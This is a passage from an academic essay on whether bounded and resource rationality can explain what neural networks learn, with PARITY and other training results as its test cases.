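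People don't calculate $h^*$ themselves. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have already found good strategies for most decisions. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) distinguish the resources needed to find a program from those needed to run it, and count only the latter against the agent's limits. Their calculation of the best program replaces the search done by evolution, culture or practice, and gives an upper bound on what those processes could achieve.

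In a neural network, training searches for the program and the forward pass runs it. Leaving out the computation used by the search is harmless if the search succeeds, but the intractability results described earlier give reason to doubt that it always does. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits too, so they don't expect people to be perfectly resource-rational. They relax their formula so that a strategy only has to be the best given the information gathered so far. This allows for something like estimation error, but not optimization error, because the relaxed formula still takes an exact maximum.

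They also point out that poor performance can come from a poor strategy, limited resources, or both. If researchers assume that the strategy is optimal, they can infer the resources from the behaviour. The same inference can go badly wrong for a network. It would lead researchers to attribute the two-layer transformer's failure to multiply to its architecture, although the same architecture succeeded when trained differently. Psychologists need some assumption of this kind because they don't know the brain's architecture in enough detail. We know a neural network's architecture exactly, so we can drop the assumption and try to account for training directly.

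### The best weights within reach

The most direct repair keeps the optimum but looks for it in a smaller set:

$$\theta_R \in \arg\min_{\theta \in R(\mathcal{T})} L(\theta),$$

where $R(\mathcal{T})$ is the reachable set of the training procedure $\mathcal{T}$.

Counting training as a constraint works best when a theorem establishes in advance which weights training can reach. For the one-unit network with two weights, gradient flow from $a = -1$ and any $w$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ leads to a loss of 1. Using the lowest reachable loss as the prediction gives this value correctly, while using the lowest loss the architecture allows gives ½.

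Usually, though, runs of the same procedure produce different results. In Springer and Kenyon's experiment, 3 of 64 minimal networks learned the Game of Life. If a 1% chance of success counts as reachable, the exact rule is in the reachable set, so the repaired account predicts that a network will learn it and is wrong about 61 of the 64. If the cutoff is 10%, the rule is excluded, and the account predicts the best of the failures instead of a typical one. To predict what one run will do, we need the probability of each outcome, and once we have those probabilities, we no longer need to look for an optimum.

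The same difficulty arises in evolution. Lieder and Griffiths agree with two commentators that what can evolve easily depends strongly on what has already evolved, and they suggest their method should account for this.

### A price on complexity

A second approach lets every weight setting compete but charges for complexity:

$$\theta_\lambda \in \arg\min_{\theta} \big[L(\theta) + \lambda K(\theta)\big].$$

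$K$ measures the network's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for complexity. In the formula's favour, Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar trade-off between loss and complexity to predict the outputs of many transformers with only three fitted numbers.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that preferring simple networks helps on new inputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, study data generated by a short program, such as whole numbers up to $N$ labelled prime or not prime. They prove that of all the ReLU networks that fit $n$ such examples, the one with the shortest description has an error rate on new numbers of at most a constant times $(\ln N)/n$. The proof works because few networks have short descriptions, and a network that is often wrong is unlikely to fit many random examples by luck. With enough examples, a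 network that fits them and has a short description is therefore probably accurate.

The constant may be large because it contains $L^3V^2$, where $L$ is the number of statements in the program and $V$ is the number of variables. The paper's outline of a prime-checking program has seven of each, so this factor is about 17,000. For numbers up to a million and an error rate of 1%, the bound could then require more examples than there are numbers in that range.

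A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns the network with the shortest description, and gradient descent may find a different one. In the LSTM experiments, for example, the perfect counter had a shorter description than any network near the best trained one. The account also depends on the choice of $K$. For any trained network, however bad, we could define a complexity measure that assigns zero to its weights and a high value to all others, and the network would then count as optimal. So we must choose $K$ independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

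### The best procedure for a budget

Russell and Subramanian moved the optimum from actions to programs because designers control programs. The developers of a neural network don't choose its weights either. They choose a training procedure, so we can repeat the move and ask for the best one:

$$\mathcal{T}^* \in \arg\min_{\text{cost}(\mathcal{T}) \le C} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{\mathcal{T}})\big].$$

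Here $C$ is the budget, $\theta_{\mathcal{T}}$ are the weights the procedure returns, and the average is over the procedure's random choices. The network is then the one produced by the best procedure within the budget, and it may have a large training gap.

Counting training as one of the constraints explains some things that the other two repairs don't, such as why developers use stochastic gradient descent. Bottou and Bousquet showed that it can be the better choice when computing time is limited, even though it minimises the training loss more slowly. In a related practical argument, Pascanu and colleagues suggest choosing optimizers for the kind of solution they lead to.

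However, if every procedure is allowed, one of them starts at the bounded-optimal weights and takes no steps. It requires no computation, so it is optimal under any compute budget, and the result is again the architecture's optimum. To avoid this, we have to count the computation used to find the procedure, but then the search for a good procedure needs its own budget, and so on. Lieder and Griffiths face the same regress. They note that choosing perfectly between strategies is even less tractable than making perfect decisions, and require only that the brain's way of choosing be good on average over the situations it is adapted to.

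We can give a similar answer for training by averaging the loss over many tasks, so that no procedure can start at the solution to all of them. A procedure may then have to do badly on one task to do well on others. Lieder and Griffiths reply this way to two critics, Davis and Marcus, suggesting that human memory may be poor at memorising ten-digit numbers because it suits navigation and social life. That could be true, but one could excuse almost any single failure this way, so the reply needs evidence that a procedure that did better on the failed task would do worse on others.

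### What each account predicts about PARITY

Suppose we train a small transformer from random weights to compute the parity of bit strings without writing intermediate steps. The architecture can probably represent parity for strings of 25 bits and of 100 bits, so we would expect success at both lengths if training reached the architecture's optimum. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, 39 runs learned parity at length 25, but Kövér and colleagues' transformers failed at length 100.

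To restrict the optimum to the reachable set, we need an estimate of that set, and average sensitivity can provide one. Any function of $n$ bits is a sum of parities of subsets of the bits, each with its own coefficient. The function's average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the size of its subset. PARITY is the parity of all $n$ bits, so if a function has average sensitivity $s$ and its correlation with PARITY is $c$, then

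$$c^2 \le \frac{s}{n}.$$

A function with outputs $\pm 1$ and correlation $c$ with parity is right on a share $(1+c)/2$ of strings. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on PARITY at lengths up to 30, where its average sensitivity $s$ is 30. If training can't reach functions with average sensitivity above 30, no reachable transformer gets more than 77% of 100-bit strings right. The account therefore predicts success at length 25 and failure at length 100, as observed. It doesn't predict how many runs succeed at length 25. The cutoff of 30 is also a guess, because a given sensitivity may be easier to reach in longer strings.

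What a complexity penalty predicts depends on how complexity is measured. PARITY is very simple when measured by description length. Even if the task is to compute the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, 100 bits are enough to specify the subset. A penalty on description length therefore wrongly predicts that transformers learn PARITY easily.

We can charge for average sensitivity instead. With squared error, the best function is then PARITY scaled down:

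$$N_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda n}\,\text{PARITY}(x),$$

with $\pm 1$ for odd and even. The penalty makes the network less confident as strings get longer, but never wrong. If its outputs are $\pm 0.99$ at length 25, $\lambda$ is about 0.0004, and the outputs at length 100 should be $\pm 0.96$, with the correct sign for every string. A constant price therefore can't explain success at one length and failure at the other. (The two experiments used different transformers, so this is only a rough test.) We could fit a new price at each length, but then success at one length would tell us nothing about the next.

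The best procedure for PARITY alone probably doesn't involve training on answers. Writing the weights by hand needs no training steps, and if the model may write out its work, training on examples with intermediate parities makes the task easy. Without such help, and if runs at length 100 practically never succeed, the best use of a small budget is to output "50% odd" for every string, which requires no training and has about the same loss as a failed run. This account therefore predicts what a sensible developer would do. To explain why an ordinary run fails, it must also assume that the developer chose the procedure for other tasks, which is true of most transformers but not of those that researchers trained on PARITY.

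Restricting the optimum to the reachable set does best in this case, but mostly because of the estimate of what training can reach, since the minimisation adds little.

### Did the network just learn what it learned?

One objection to this is that if we know the reachable set only from the results of training, calling a network the best within reach means only that it learned what it learned. The real explanation is the history of training, meaning the starting weights, the order of the data and the steps that followed. In the one-unit network, the constant value of $a^2 - w^2$ and the starting point fully determine the result, leaving nothing for an optimum to explain. History also explains changes that no fixed optimum can, such as the rise and fall of label copying in the transformer that Singh and colleagues trained.

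Psychologists have heard a version of this complaint. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) write that in their method the optimality assumption is "maintained (but not tested)". If people do worse than predicted, the researchers revise their theory of the limits on people's experience, mental mechanisms and goals. With enough freedom to revise these limits, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers must either base the limits they assume on evidence or test them, though they agree that there is no established way to identify them yet. They also say that successful predictions can show that the optimality assumption is useful, but not that people really are resource-rational.

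Lewis and colleagues also require researchers to derive the optimum without using the data they want to explain, a rule that would help with networks too. They describe a task in which people respond to a tone by speaking and to a pattern by pressing a button. Two theories of the mind differ only in whether people can select several responses at once or just one. For each theory, the researchers work out the best timing of the two responses under the experiment's points system, and only then compare it with what people did. The comparison therefore tests whether people have that limit.

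We can handle reachability the same way if we measure it before training on the task. We have at least three candidate measures, and each yields predictions that could be wrong.

Bounding the gradient signal requires no training run. For a parity of 3 bits out of 30, the variance bound limited the signal to 1.6% of $G$. For a parity of 15 bits out of 30, the limit is only 0.008%, because there are about 155 million ways to choose the 15 bits. Gradient descent should therefore learn parities of few bits far sooner, which matches the experiments described earlier.

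At length 100, average sensitivity correctly predicts that FIRST is easier than PARITY, while solution volume, as used in Kövér and colleagues' theorem, wrongly suggests that neither can be learned. Because solution volume made a wrong prediction, the charge that it is circular can't be right.

These measures can also disagree, which allows sharper tests. The parity of 3 bits out of 100 has an average sensitivity of 3, while MAJORITY on 101 bits has one of about 8, so by sensitivity the parity should be easier. But MAJORITY has a correlation of about 0.08 with every single bit, and the parity has none with any of them, so by gradient signal the parity should take longer to learn. The long plateaus that Barak, Edelman and colleagues saw on small parities fit the gradient-signal prediction. Perhaps sensitivity better predicts which solutions are stable once training finds them, and the gradient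 signal better predicts how long training takes to find them. Someone could check this by ranking a few dozen new functions by each measure and training networks on all of them.

So the reply to the objection succeeds for claims about what training can't reach. It is weaker for claims about which network a particular run will produce, because training may be able to reach several very different networks. In that case, the defenders of history are right that the result depends on the details of the run.

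### Limits of an architecture, behaviour of a network

Icard's *Resource Rationality* gives the theory of rationality two roles, as a standard for judging agents and as a source of hypotheses about how their minds work. For neural networks, these roles require different amounts of information about training.

Bounded optimality can serve as a standard without counting training as a constraint. One layer of linear self-attention can't get its loss below 3.55 on ten-dimensional regression with 20 examples, whatever the optimizer or the amount of data. An engineer who needs a lower loss has to change the architecture. Someone who wants to be sure that a network will never be able to do something also needs a limit on the architecture, because only that covers every future training run, including runs by other people. Low test scores aren't enough, since the transformer that got 1% of products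 right had an architecture that could get all of them right.

Bounded optimality, as a hypothesis about how a network works, depends on training even when the training gap is zero. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two networks on combinations of formats. Both were optimal for their training distribution, but only one handled unfamiliar combinations well. Predicting which one required knowing which optimizer had trained each network.
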